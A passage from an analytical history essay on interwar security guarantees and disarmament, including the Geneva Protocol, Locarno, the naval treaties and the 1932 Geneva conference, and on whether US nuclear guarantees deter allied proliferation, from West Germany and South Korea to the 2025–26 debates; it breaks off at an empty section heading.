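The Assembly adopted a similar test two months later. MacDonald and the new French prime minister, Édouard Herriot, jointly proposed a new attempt, and on 2 October 1924 the Assembly unanimously recommended the Geneva Protocol to the League's members. The official commentary, *Arbitration, Security and Reduction of Armaments* (Politis and Benes, 1924), explains that the drafters added compulsory arbitration to the earlier pairing of security and disarmament. Signatories would submit every dispute to peaceful settlement. A state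 that went to war after refusing arbitration, or after rejecting the result, would count as the aggressor unless the Council unanimously decided otherwise.

The Protocol reversed the effect of the unanimity rule. A single dissenting vote, which could have protected an aggressor under the Draft Treaty, could now stop the Council from clearing a state that had refused arbitration. Where no presumption of aggression applied and the Council could not agree, it had to order an armistice, and any state that rejected or broke it became the aggressor.

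Under the Protocol, once the Council called for sanctions, every signatory had to cooperate "loyally and effectively", as far as its location and its forces allowed. Each government would still command its own troops. Benes wrote that a state would still decide what it would do, but no longer what it should do. The Protocol set no penalty for a signatory that did too little. States could choose to tell the Council in advance which forces they would send. This would help other states decide how far they could disarm.

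The Protocol's guarantee depended on disarmament. The Protocol would come into force only if a conference planned for June 1925 adopted a plan for reducing arms. The whole agreement would lapse if states did not carry out the plan, and a single state that failed to do its part would lose the benefits. Miller points out that nothing obliged governments to agree to any particular plan. He also thought that "carrying out" the plan probably meant ratifying it, since scrapping the weapons might take a very long time. On that reading, the guarantee would have become permanent before anyone could verify whether the weapons had been scrapped.

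Britain's next government, under the Conservatives, rejected the Protocol in March 1925. MacDonald's government had complained that the Draft Treaty's guarantee was too uncertain, and the Protocol had made it more certain. Britain's second refusal suggests that its objection to the burden on the guarantor was harder to overcome than its objection to the uncertainty.

The Locarno treaty of October 1925 covered much less ground. France, Germany and Belgium promised not to attack one another, and accepted their existing borders and the demilitarised Rhineland. Britain and Italy promised to help the victim of any violation. France finally had a British guarantee in force, but it did not cover Germany's eastern borders with France's allies Poland and Czechoslovakia. British officers also could not easily prepare for war alongside the French army, because their government had made the same promise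 to Germany. So Locarno lacked the advance plan that the British reply of 1924 had called essential to effective help. The parties set no figures for disarmament and declared only that the settlement would hasten the reductions foreseen in Article 8.

### Inspecting a defeated country

Allied officers had meanwhile been inspecting Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. They supervised the destruction of weapons and checked that Germany stayed within the treaty's limits, which included distinguishing civil from military aviation. Coe and Vaynman conclude that this supervision was good enough. French officials, who had good reason to ask for more, admitted in 1921–22 that it had worked, and British officials worried in the mid-1920s about how they would check on Germany without it.

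These opinions show that contemporaries valued the inspectors, but they do not prove that the inspectors found everything. Grey told the Lords in July 1924 that Allied control had already broken down once, and it ended altogether in January 1927. Germany accepted inspection because it had lost a war, so its case is weak evidence of what a state would agree to freely.

By the time the Disarmament Conference opened, French intelligence knew of many German violations. Germany spent more on its forces than an army of the permitted size needed, and it had too many non-commissioned officers, who could train and lead a much larger force. It was secretly acquiring forbidden weapons and sending pilots to train in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors would have had no access even if they had stayed in Germany. The French delegation collected the evidence in a dossier and threatened several times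 to publish it.

France detected at least some of Germany's violations through its own intelligence, but it lacked a response that its former allies would support. Despite these violations, Germany kept most of the benefits of the settlement after 1927.

### Warships

The great powers agreed to limits on warships without inspectors. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, they allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. They also capped the size of the ships and their guns and stopped most new construction for ten years. At London in 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan added limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

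A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, in one of a few large yards. The British Admiralty said in 1921 that it would soon hear of a new battleship from one source or another, and the French agreed that a country could hardly lay a keel without the world knowing. The Admiralty told the Cabinet in 1932 that inspection was unnecessary for counting ships or checking the size of their guns. Spies might miss a ship that was slightly too heavy, but a small excess would not change the balance, and a large one would be obvious. For these reasons Coe and Vaynman count the treaties as closed deals.

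Armies and air forces were hard to separate from civilian manpower and industry. British officials noted in 1921 that any German man of military age was a potential soldier, and that conscription gave the French air force an almost unlimited reserve of skilled mechanics. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. The United States refused to discuss direct limits on military aircraft at the Washington Conference because it saw no way to verify the line between civilian industry and military use.

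Two other terms of the Washington settlement helped persuade Japan to accept a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, a concession that the visibility of battleships does not explain. In the Four-Power Treaty, the United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect one another's island possessions in the Pacific, and to consult if a dispute arose or an outsider threatened them. The treaty replaced Japan's alliance with Britain, so Japan gave up an ally for what amounted to a negative security assurance with a promise to talk.

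The naval treaty also barred the United States, Britain and Japan from building new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, including American-held Guam and the Philippines. Without a strong base in the western Pacific, an American fleet would have had to fight thousands of miles from its main repair yards, and Japan could defend its home waters with fewer ships. The ban therefore served partly as a security guarantee. It improved Japan's position if relations broke down, and it did not rely on anyone coming to Japan's rescue.

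The naval treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, while countries kept building other weapons. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934 and the treaties expired two years later, so it did not have to deceive anyone to escape the limits. Because monitoring was easy, the other powers could see that the naval race was about to resume, but monitoring could not keep Japan in the treaties.

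### The Disarmament Conference

For land and air forces, the League spent six years preparing a draft convention that left the permitted figures blank. The World Disarmament Conference met at Geneva in February 1932 to fill them in, but the most important positions were already fixed. France had announced on 21 July 1931 that its forces were at the lowest point consistent with its security and could be reduced only if Britain and the United States made new commitments. On 15 December the British Cabinet decided to offer no guarantees in Europe beyond Locarno. A British summary of the discussions that month gave public opposition to further military commitments as the main reason.

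Over the next twenty months, governments put forward six main plans, which Davies describes.

| Plan | Protection for France | Arms and supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Tardieu (France), February 1932 | An international police force and stronger League guarantees | States transfer forces to the League; civil aviation comes under international control; German limits stay |
| Brüning (Germany), April 1932 | None | Germany may have 200,000 soldiers or militia, and keeps its limits on "offensive" weapons if others adopt them |
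| Hoover (United States), June 1932 | None | A cut of about one third; no bombers, tanks, heavy guns, or chemical or biological weapons |
| Paul-Boncour (France), November 1932 | A mutual assistance pact among continental European states; Britain and America only consult | National militias; heavy weapons go to an international force |
| MacDonald (Britain), March 1933 | Consultation if a state breaks or threatens the 1928 Kellogg–Briand Pact, which renounced war | 200,000 soldiers each for France and Germany; German equality within five years; a permanent supervisory commission |
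| MacDonald plan with French changes, September 1933 | The same | Four years of supervision before France reduces its forces |

Tardieu's proposal on civil aviation addressed a real problem, since governments could turn airliners into bombers and international control might have stopped them. But Britain ignored the plan, and one of its designers, Louis Aubert, privately called its central idea of common action against aggressors unreal and valued it as a tactic for winning over the public.

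Brüning, the German chancellor, needed a success abroad because support for the Nazis was rising. MacDonald and the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, agreed that Brüning's proposals could be the basis of a settlement. André Tardieu, by then prime minister, was due in Geneva to discuss them on 29 April 1932. He cancelled the day before because of laryngitis, and on 30 May President Hindenburg dismissed Brüning.

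Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union accepted Hoover's plan, but France refused because it did not address security. Britain's foreign secretary also rejected almost all of it, including the naval cuts and the abolition of tanks and bombing. The American army would have lost little, because the plan's one-third cut did not apply to the forces a country needed for internal order. German delegates walked out in July over the refusal to recognise Germany's equal rights, and returned after Britain, France and the United States endorsed "equality of rights in a system which would provide security for all nations". Hitler was already chancellor when the conference met again on 31 January 1933.

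French policy had changed by November 1932. Joseph Paul-Boncour, the war minister in a new centre-left government, feared that the world would blame France if the disarmament conference failed, and that an unrestrained Germany would then rearm. In his plan that month, he asked Britain and the United States only to consult, which both had already said they would do. The French military chiefs objected that the plan would leave the country defenceless, but he went ahead with it.

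### Supervision instead of a guarantee

In 1933 France went further and tried to replace a guarantee with verification. Pierre Cot, the air minister, thought strict supervision could keep France safe, and he influenced Édouard Daladier, prime minister since January. In June the government essentially accepted the MacDonald plan, provided that supervision was first tested for four years. France would then begin to destroy its heavy weapons and reduce its army to 200,000. The British ambassador reported that French opinion would accept only a "stormproof" convention or continued superiority in arms.

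The French had reason to ask for a trial, since Germany had been evading the Treaty of Versailles for years. But a trial could have shown only whether inspectors gained access and could find violations while France was still strong. It could not have shown how Germany would behave once France had disarmed and Germany had more to gain by cheating. A German government that meant to break the agreement would have had good reason to comply for four years and rearm in the fifth.

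Supervision would have applied to Britain too, which alarmed its ministers. The Admiralty had warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. In June 1933 the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister for the navy, spoke of "the bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that permanent inspection would show France that Britain's promise under Locarno was worth nothing. The Americans disliked inspections because they did not want Japan to learn about their defences in the Philippines.

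Britain's worry was unusual because it was about what a friendly country would discover. Locarno could reassure France only while nobody examined the forces behind it. If someone had, France would have lost confidence, but it would also have learned the truth about those forces before reducing its army in reliance on British help.

Coe and Vaynman argue that British resistance to inspection wrecked the attempts at general disarmament. That resistance was certainly an obstacle, but their account does not fit the last months of the negotiations well. On 22 September 1933, three months after ministers discussed how inspection could expose Britain's shortage of arms, Britain accepted the French trial period under American pressure, but Germany refused. British ministers may have expected the inspectors to concentrate on Germany, or Germany to refuse, but fear of exposure did not stop them from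 agreeing.

Germany left the conference and the League on 14 October. Hitler then offered to limit his army to 300,000 men and his air force to half the size of the French one, under the supervision of an international commission. He therefore did not openly object to supervision, but he wanted to start rearming at once and asked for a larger army than Brüning had requested. On 17 April 1934 the French foreign minister, Louis Barthou, replied in a note to the British ambassador that Germany's new defence estimates made further negotiation impossible. The conference adjourned for the last time in June.

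### Who was to blame

Most people in Britain blamed France. Major-General A. C. Temperley, in his memoir of Geneva, and the chronicler John Wheeler-Bennett both thought Tardieu had thrown away the best chance of agreement in April 1932. They also blamed the trial period for the final breakdown. Temperley wrote that the word "trial" made the proposal hopeless because it treated Germany like a convict on parole.

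The French historian Maurice Vaïsse defends France on the grounds that it had no sea to protect it, knew that Germany was cheating, and had already lost one guarantee. French governments lasted nine months on average and faced a hostile right-wing press. At a disarmament rally in Paris in November 1931, some 700 members of a nationalist veterans' group shouted down the speakers and attacked the foreign guests. The government narrowly survived a vote of confidence over how the police handled the riot.

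Dick Richardson and Carolyn Kitching shift much of the blame to Britain, and argue that the Cabinet decision of December 1931 doomed the conference before it opened. They also criticise Britain for insisting on a right to aerial bombing for "police" purposes in its empire when most countries wanted to abolish it. British papers support the charge of indifference. MacDonald said at the outset that it mattered little whether other nations believed the British case as long as the public at home heard it, and Foreign Office officials described the 1933 MacDonald Plan as a demonstration for domestic consumption.

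Davies argues that France conceded more than any other great power. It began by demanding Anglo-American guarantees, the transfer of weapons to the League and permanent limits on Germany, and by September 1933 it had dropped all three. The record supports Davies on how far France moved, but the size of its concessions is a less reliable measure of good faith. A government loses little by dropping demands it did not expect to win, and Aubert's private remarks suggest that the Tardieu plan partly consisted of such demands. But France had wanted a British and American guarantee since 1919, and accepting German equality and a much smaller French army without one was a real sacrifice.

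Timing counts against both France and Britain. Davies grants that the French concessions may have come too late, and doubts that any German government after Brüning's would have accepted an agreement that did not let it rearm at once. If he is right, the trial period gave Hitler a good excuse to leave, but removing it would not have saved the conference. Reassurance would have had little effect on a government that preferred to rearm whatever France did.

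April 1932 therefore remains the most plausible missed opportunity. Brüning wanted to double Germany's troops to 200,000, and he offered France no security in return for giving up its heavy weapons. A stronger British commitment might have supplied that security, so Tardieu's absence and the Cabinet's refusal both mattered. But Britain had already promised at Locarno to help France against a German attack, and ministers privately doubted that they had the forces to keep that promise. Another promise would have added little unless Britain had also rebuilt some of its military strength, and the Cabinet would have had to defend that spending to voters who expected the conference to reduce it.

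## Whether an ally's guarantee keeps states from building nuclear weapons

The kind of guarantee that France could not get in 1919 became common after the Second World War. The United States promised to defend Western Europe, Japan and South Korea, stationed troops there and extended its nuclear deterrence to them. American governments came to want the protected states to forgo their own nuclear weapons in return.

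Allies have a mixed record of forgoing nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) counts about thirty states that have at least considered getting them since 1945, more than half of them aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of fourteen NATO allies had considered it, compared with one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in Europe. Only two of the fourteen, Britain and France, built the weapons.

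### How a promise can replace a weapon

A nuclear weapon protects a state by making an attack on it too dangerous. An ally's nuclear weapons can do the same if the attacker thinks the ally might use them, and the chance does not have to be high. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from a successful invasion and lose 300 in a nuclear reply. If the chance of a reply is 5 percent, invading brings an expected gain of 9.5 and an expected loss of 15, so the attacker is better off not invading.

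Convincing a protected state that its ally will defend it is harder than deterring an attacker. Sukin's *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* quotes Denis Healey, a British defence minister in the 1960s, who thought that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians but that Europeans needed 95 percent to feel reassured. An attacker can avoid the danger by not attacking, but the protected state has no such choice and may be conquered if the attacker misjudges the risk and the guarantor then stays out.

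An ally that doubts its guarantee could build its own nuclear weapons, but Betts (2025) points to several drawbacks. Doing so may undermine the alliance altogether. It also takes time, which tempts the local enemy to strike before the weapons are ready. The state would also face criticism and sanctions for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised since 1970 not to acquire nuclear weapons.

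### What makes allies believe it

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each member then takes "such action as it deems necessary", and the treaty does not mention nuclear weapons. Some scholars still put great weight on alliance treaties because they are public and a guarantor that broke one would damage its reputation. They also consider democracies especially reliable, since governments that need a legislature's approval make such promises selectively. Lanoszka is less convinced, because no world government can force a guarantor to keep its word and the written commitments are often vague.

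He argues that allies therefore look for troops stationed on their territory. These troops can fight, and if an enemy attacks them, their government will find it hard to stay out of the war. In his view, allies care about these troops even more than about short-range nuclear weapons based there. An ally that expects a large withdrawal, or suddenly faces one, will begin to consider building a bomb.

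Whether allies trust a guarantee also depends on what the guarantor stands to lose. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, the United States might lose New York by defending Paris, and Europeans wondered whether any president would accept that risk. But Sukin points out that if a guarantor with many allies failed to answer a nuclear threat against one of them, it would find it harder to deter threats against the others and perhaps against itself.

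Making a guarantee more believable may embolden the ally to press its quarrels harder and drag the guarantor into an unwanted war. If the guarantor loosens the commitment to avoid this, the ally fears abandonment and the enemy may see an opportunity. Allies can also fear being drawn into war, because a determined guarantor might start or escalate one that they would have to fight on their own soil.

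### What the statistical studies found

Most statistical work compares many countries over time to test whether those with a guarantee were less likely to explore, seriously pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. In early work, some scholars found that a defence pact with a nuclear power reduced the likelihood, while others found no effect. To find out why the results differed, Bleek and Lorber (2014), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, repeated the analysis with better data on nuclear guarantees. They concluded that guarantees significantly reduce their recipients' tendency to proliferate. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), in *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, report that the relationship held for exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons. These results are good evidence about the direction of the effect, but their statistical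 significance does not establish that the effect is large.

Reiter (2014), in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, found strong evidence that hosting an ally's nuclear weapons reduces a state's motive to acquire its own, very limited evidence that alliances do so, and no evidence that foreign troops do. The last result seems to conflict with Lanoszka's view that troops are the most important sign of commitment, but the two may be compatible because Lanoszka's argument is mainly about sudden withdrawals. South Korea had tens of thousands of American soldiers on its territory throughout the 1970s, so a test that recorded only their presence would classify it as well protected during the years it was seeking a bomb.

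Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser reached a different result when they studied whether guarantees prevent attacks. Writing for LSE (2014), they concluded that a public alliance with a nuclear power promotes peace, and that stationing nuclear weapons abroad is no more effective. If they and Reiter are both right, the weapons do more to reassure the ally than to deter the enemy, which is roughly consistent with Healey's percentages. In a separate study, summarised by Gartzke and Kroenig, Fuhrmann and Sechser also found that nuclear powers station weapons abroad to protect allies and to extend the range of their own forces, and do not seem to consider non-proliferation when choosing where. So Reiter's result probably does not come from weapons being sent to the allies most likely to want a bomb, although it could still reflect other differences between the host countries and the rest.

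More recent evidence comes from a survey of 110 foreign-policy officials and experts in sixteen European NATO countries, who answered between November 2023 and March 2024. About half were serving or former officials. They rated their support for their own country acquiring nuclear weapons from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), and then again under several hypothetical scenarios.

| Situation | Average support | Increase |
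|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.9 | |
| Their country doubles its defence spending over five years | 2.06 | 8% |
| The United States will defend it only if it spends more | 2.18 | 15% |
| The United States refuses to defend it, or withdraws its troops | 2.35 | 24% |

Nearly half of respondents named the American alliance as the main reason their government was not seeking nuclear weapons. But even when they imagined that the United States had refused to defend them, most still opposed their country getting nuclear weapons. Threats tied to a demand did less damage than unconditional signs of abandonment, so a guarantor may be able to press its allies to spend more on defence without driving many of them towards nuclear weapons.

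The sample was small and did not represent the wider foreign-policy community. Respondents also had a reason to exaggerate, since warning that abandonment would lead to proliferation might help prevent abandonment. If they did exaggerate, the true effects would be even smaller. But they were imagining an American withdrawal while the United States was leading support for Ukraine, and officials who had lived through a real withdrawal might answer differently.

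### Why the comparisons can mislead

Guarantors do not choose their allies at random. In a hypothetical group of 100 states, twenty are badly threatened and each has a 40 percent chance of seeking a bomb, while the other eighty each have a 5 percent chance. If a guarantor protects the twenty threatened states and halves their risk to 20 percent, they are still four times as likely to seek a bomb as the unprotected states. Simply comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that guarantees cause proliferation. Lanoszka's counts of American and Soviet allies may partly reflect this problem.

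The bias can also run the other way, making guarantees look more effective than they are. If a guarantor protects only states that have already decided against nuclear weapons, its guarantees will appear to work every time, even though they changed nothing. Researchers can adjust for measurable threats, such as a powerful neighbour, but it is much harder to observe whether a government privately wants nuclear weapons.

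A nuclear programme may also prompt a guarantee. Phillips, in *Securing guarantees*, argues that a great power may strengthen its commitment to protect a state that seems to be heading for a bomb. States know this and may advertise their interest in nuclear weapons. In 1974 Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, said that his country would not risk its economic future on a nuclear programme if its conventional arms needs were met. Pakistan had begun its weapons programme two years earlier, so his remark is poor evidence that more conventional arms would have stopped it.

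### West Germany: protection with a threat attached

Case histories can show motives that the statistics miss. In 1954, as it prepared to join NATO, West Germany promised not to manufacture nuclear weapons on its territory. The promise did not stop it from acquiring them elsewhere or sharing an ally's, and in 1957 and 1958 it discussed joint nuclear work with France and Italy. Its leaders also had reasons to doubt American protection. President Kennedy accused Europeans of free riding and, according to American Affairs, repeatedly threatened to withdraw large numbers of troops.

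West Germany signed the NPT in 1969. A common explanation is that the American guarantee had made a national bomb unnecessary. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that the guarantee was not enough and that the United States also had to threaten to abandon West Germany militarily.

Lanoszka finds this argument puzzling, because if fear of abandonment makes a state want a bomb, a threat to abandon it should make it want one more. An invented example shows how the argument and Lanoszka's point can both be true. An ally has a 2 percent chance of being attacked in any year, and would lose 1,000 if attacked without help. With no guarantee, its expected loss is 20 a year. A bomb takes five years to build, costs 5 a year from the start, and removes the danger once it is ready. The table shows the ally's total expected loss over twenty years.

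| Ally's trust in the guarantee | No bomb | Bomb, guarantee kept | Bomb, guarantee withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| 60% | 160 | 140 | 200 |
| 40% | 240 | 160 | 200 |

An ally that is 80 percent confident its guarantor would help would not build a bomb, even if it could keep the guarantee. At 60 percent it would build one if it could keep the guarantee, but not if starting the programme meant facing five years alone. At 40 percent it would build one despite the threat of losing the guarantee, because it already expects to be largely on its own. The threat changes the decision only when confidence is between one half and two thirds. A guarantor therefore has to persuade its ally of two things that are hard to reconcile, that it will probably help if the ally shows restraint and that it will certainly leave if the ally does not.

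West Germany was vulnerable to such a threat because it faced Soviet armies across its border and could not have replaced American forces quickly. But in the 1960s NATO also created a Nuclear Planning Group that gave West Germany a voice in nuclear policy, and a new government under Willy Brandt, which wanted better relations with the East, signed the treaty. Gerzhoy argues persuasively that protection alone had not secured West German restraint. It is harder to say how much of that restraint came from the threat and how much from the consultation and Brandt's diplomacy.

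### South Korea: stopping a programme that had begun

South Korea began its nuclear weapons programme while under an American guarantee. The United States had told its Asian allies to take more responsibility for their own defence, and in 1971 it withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee's government responded by secretly looking into nuclear weapons, and arranged to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium, a bomb fuel, from used reactor fuel.

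Between 1974 and 1976 the United States pressed South Korea to stop. It pushed Seoul into ratifying the NPT in 1975 and got the French purchase cancelled the following year. Park's government depended on the United States for its security and for much of its civilian nuclear industry, so Washington could threaten to withdraw its support for both.

The problem soon returned. Jimmy Carter had promised in his 1976 campaign to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea. In mid-1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States could prevent a weapons programme by giving South Korea the same "nuclear umbrella" as Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had a defence treaty and American nuclear weapons on its soil. The treaty had not changed, but the planned withdrawal had made the guarantee harder to believe. Carter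 eventually abandoned the plan, but South Korea was still violating the rules on inspected nuclear material in the early 1980s.

Bleek and Lorber use South Korea as evidence that guarantees work, while Lanoszka uses it to warn against giving the United States too much credit. He argues that the state of its programme made South Korea an easy target, and that American officials happened to be eager to show their commitment to non-proliferation. He concludes that deterring an ally's interest in nuclear weapons is easier than eliminating it afterwards.

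His main reason is that a guarantor must first restore the ally's trust in its promise, and the circumstances that damaged that trust may not have changed. Threatening to withdraw more troops could make matters worse. He therefore thinks economic and technological pressure works best, provided the ally depends on the guarantor in those areas.

A guarantor's threat to withdraw protection also becomes less effective as a weapons programme nears completion. In the invented example, an ally with 60 percent trust would not start a five-year programme if it expected to lose its protection. But if it had secretly completed four of the five years, finishing would leave it exposed for only one more year. It would then finish despite the threat, because its expected loss over the next twenty years would be 120, compared with 160 if it stopped. Inspectors can therefore make a guarantor's pressure more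 effective by discovering a programme early.

### When weak states can build a bomb

A state without a protector may want nuclear weapons and still be unable to get them. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs 2014) argues that a state needs both willingness and opportunity to build nuclear weapons. It is willing only if it faces a grave threat that a reliable ally does not cover. It has the opportunity if it is strong enough relative to its enemies to deter or survive a preventive attack. A weak state needs an ally to protect it while it builds, but a guarantee that covered every serious threat would remove its reason to build.

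On this account, the weak states most likely to acquire a bomb are those with a protector they only partly trust. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) sorts its case studies by how close an ally each state had, and the results fit this account quite well. Of the four states with essentially no ally (Brazil, the Soviet Union, Iraq and Iran), only the Soviet Union, by far the most powerful, built a bomb. Of the eight with loose allies, six built one (China, Israel, India, South Africa, North Korea and Pakistan) and two did not (Sweden and Taiwan). Of the four with close allies, France built one, while Japan, South Korea and West Germany did not.

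These sixteen cases are not a random sample, and knowing the outcome might change whether a historian judges an ally to have been "loose". Still, the pattern helps to explain why weakening a guarantee can be more dangerous than never having offered one. A guarantor that partly withdraws may give its ally a motive to build nuclear weapons while still providing enough protection to do so. The pattern also suggests that a threat of complete abandonment should work best on a weak ally with a dangerous neighbour, since that ally would be least able to risk years without protection while it built a weapon.

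### When the guarantor is too willing to fight

Sukin argues that a believable guarantee can backfire, which challenges the assumption so far that allies want the guarantor to be more committed. The guarantor may be more willing to fight than the ally, because the war would probably take place in or near the ally's territory. It may also act aggressively in one crisis to impress its other allies. And the steps that show its commitment, such as moving nuclear weapons closer to the enemy, can make a war more likely.

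An ally with this fear wants more influence over its guarantor. It can ask for consultation in a crisis or for a rule that both governments must approve a launch, but guarantors tend to refuse the arrangements that would really restrain them. It can also try to gain influence by building stronger forces of its own. Some British leaders made this argument for the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. Lord Salisbury, a senior minister in Churchill's government, worried that without such weapons Britain could not stop impatient people in Washington from plunging the world into war.

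If guarantees replace national weapons, a more credible guarantee should reduce support for those weapons. Sukin tested this on 1,233 people in Britain in April and May 2021. They read about a Russian attack on a NATO country, in versions that made the American guarantee more or less credible, and then gave their views on investing in the British armed forces. Sukin found little evidence that credible guarantees reduced support for British weapons. Instead, they raised fears of being drawn into an American-led conflict and increased support for investing in British nuclear forces.

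She considers Britain a hard test, since its public is relatively willing to use force and its government has unusual influence in Washington. But it was an easy test in another respect, because Britain already has nuclear weapons, so respondents could support spending more on them without the country having to leave the NPT, face sanctions or risk a preventive attack. Their answers are good evidence that the fear exists, but weaker evidence that it would lead a non-nuclear ally to start a programme.

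Reiter also argues that a threatened state may refuse to host foreign nuclear weapons if it fears they could drag it into a war. Whether this fear outweighs the fear of abandonment probably depends on the ally. *NATO's Nuclear Types* attributes the differences among allies to their vulnerability to a nuclear adversary and their military spending and capacity. A frontline state with a small army has more reason to fear abandonment than one farther away with its own nuclear forces. If a guarantor stations more weapons in the region to reassure the first state, it may therefore alarm the second.

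Outside the alliances, China, Russia and countries in the Global South have criticised American guarantees for undermining non-proliferation and strategic stability, according to van Hooft's *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026).

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Doubts about American protection grew much stronger after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. CNAS's *The U.S. Military Needs to Relearn Nuclear Signaling* (2025) described the American deterrent as losing credibility while the administration reconsidered its alliances. It also described national nuclear weapons as a legitimate policy option in Japan, South Korea and Ukraine. Dalton (2026), in *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, adds Germany, Poland and Sweden to the countries with some public debate about acquiring nuclear weapons. He finds this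 change jarring because for decades the main worries were about states such as North Korea, Iraq, Libya and Iran.

The four capitals where the issue matters most to American alliances are in different positions.

- **Seoul.** President Yoon Suk-yeol raised nuclear weapons as a policy option in January 2023. In April he reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT in a joint declaration with the United States, and conservative media accused him of giving up the country's right to protect itself. South Korea has since expanded abilities that would shorten the route to a bomb while formally remaining committed to the treaty. In a 2024 survey by Victor Cha, 53 percent of South Korean elites opposed nuclear weapons, but a majority favoured them if an "America First" policy that denigrated allies returned to Washington.
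- **Tokyo.** Since 1967, Japanese governments have professed a policy of not possessing, making or admitting nuclear weapons. Japan has the technology to enrich uranium and separate plutonium, so its restraint depends more on politics than on ability.
- **Warsaw.** President Karol Nawrocki said in February 2026 that Poland should "begin work" on nuclear defences. That could mean Polish weapons or a larger part in an ally's nuclear plans.
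- **Berlin.** Shortly before he became chancellor in 2025, Friedrich Merz proposed talks with France and Britain about extending their nuclear protection to Germany. This would replace or supplement one guarantor with others, and would let Germany keep the renunciation of nuclear weapons that it repeated when it reunified in 1990.

Advocates of "friendly proliferation" think the United States should tolerate or even help allies that want nuclear weapons. They argue that nuclear-armed allies could defend themselves, make collective defence more credible and free American forces to concentrate on China, and that the United States could then stay out of smaller regional wars.

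Dalton replies that the United States would remain exposed as long as it kept its alliances and its troops in the region. If a nuclear-armed Japan fought China over disputed territory, Japan would still expect American help and China would still plan to strike American bases. Nuclear-armed allies might also take more risks. He cites Yoon's decision in 2024 to fly drones over Pyongyang, apparently to provoke an attack that would let him declare martial law. Allies would also still have the weapons if their relations with the United States broke down. The United States overlooked Pakistan's programme in the 1980s because it needed help in Afghanistan, and technology from that programme later reached North Korea, Iran and Libya.

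The advocates could fairly answer that the United States would reduce its exposure by leaving the alliance once its ally had a bomb. But leaving would undermine the better collective defence they promise. The prospect of losing American protection would also give the ally a reason to hesitate, since it would need that protection most in the years before its weapons were ready. Dalton thinks the danger would ease only after the ally had a force of perhaps a hundred weapons or more that could survive an attack. Until then the ally could face sabotage, sanctions or military strikes. China has already punished South Korea and Japan economically for actions that probably harmed its interests much less than a nuclear programme would.

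Cost is another objection. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, told Europeans in January 2026 that defending themselves without the United States would require 10 percent of national income rather than 5. This is a round number from someone arguing against European independence, and it covers much more than warheads. Dalton makes the firmer point that nuclear weapons rarely deter small attacks, so most nuclear states have also had to keep building conventional forces.

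He also doubts that the United States could limit the permission to its favourites. If it tolerated a German bomb, Poland might want one too, and a Japanese bomb would probably push South Korea the same way. Russia and China could begin to help their own friends. American assistance would violate Article I of the NPT, and without a working treaty the United States would depend more on force to stop programmes it disliked. Its June 2025 bombing of Iran's underground facilities caused great damage but did not end Iran's option to build a bomb.

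Dalton makes a strong case that a world with more nuclear-armed allies would be more dangerous than one with reliable American guarantees. But that comparison doesn't help an ally that no longer expects a reliable guarantee. He concedes that the United States has lost some of its power to coerce allies, and that they have probably already allowed for the chance of being abandoned. If so, they are close to the last row of the West German example, where threatening to leave no longer changes the decision. He proposes that governments state openly that security guarantees and economic cooperation depend on the allies' restraint. That could make the consequences of building weapons clearer, but it will not restrain an ally that doubts the United States will keep its side of the bargain.

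Even so, allied proliferation is not inevitable. Henry Kissinger wrote in 1963 that nothing could be done to stop Europe if it wanted a nuclear capability, but no other European ally has acquired one since. The European survey also suggests that doubts about the guarantee would change fewer minds than the public debate implies, at least at first.

### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

States can forgo nuclear weapons without a guarantee. Sweden and Switzerland gave up their nuclear ambitions without joining an alliance. A state that is unlikely to be attacked also has little need for a protector. A Brazilian navy minister of the early 1980s said it would be stupid for Brazil to build an atomic bomb because the country had no threats.

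Guarantees are not sufficient either. Britain and France built nuclear weapons while they were members of NATO, and South Korea started a weapons programme while American nuclear weapons were on its territory. *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* (2014) uses the design of the treaties to explain why the American commitment seemed more effective in Asia than in Europe. But it counts South Korea and Taiwan as states that did not pursue nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the programmes the United States had to suppress in both. American pressure as well as protection contributed to their restraint.

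A believable guarantee is probably the most useful single measure for keeping a seriously threatened state from building nuclear weapons. It is more useful if the guarantor can punish the ally for a secret programme and has inspectors who would find one early. The guarantor has to maintain the guarantee through every election and change of policy for as long as the threat lasts, because an ally that loses confidence even once may acquire nuclear weapons and never give them up.

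## Neutral states and written assurances

The League of Nations' Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance promised military help to members that had reduced their forces. In 1924 governments sent the League their comments on the draft, which gave small states an unusual chance to explain what would let them disarm. The replies the League published from Finland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden differ roughly according to how much danger each country faced.

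### Five answers to the League

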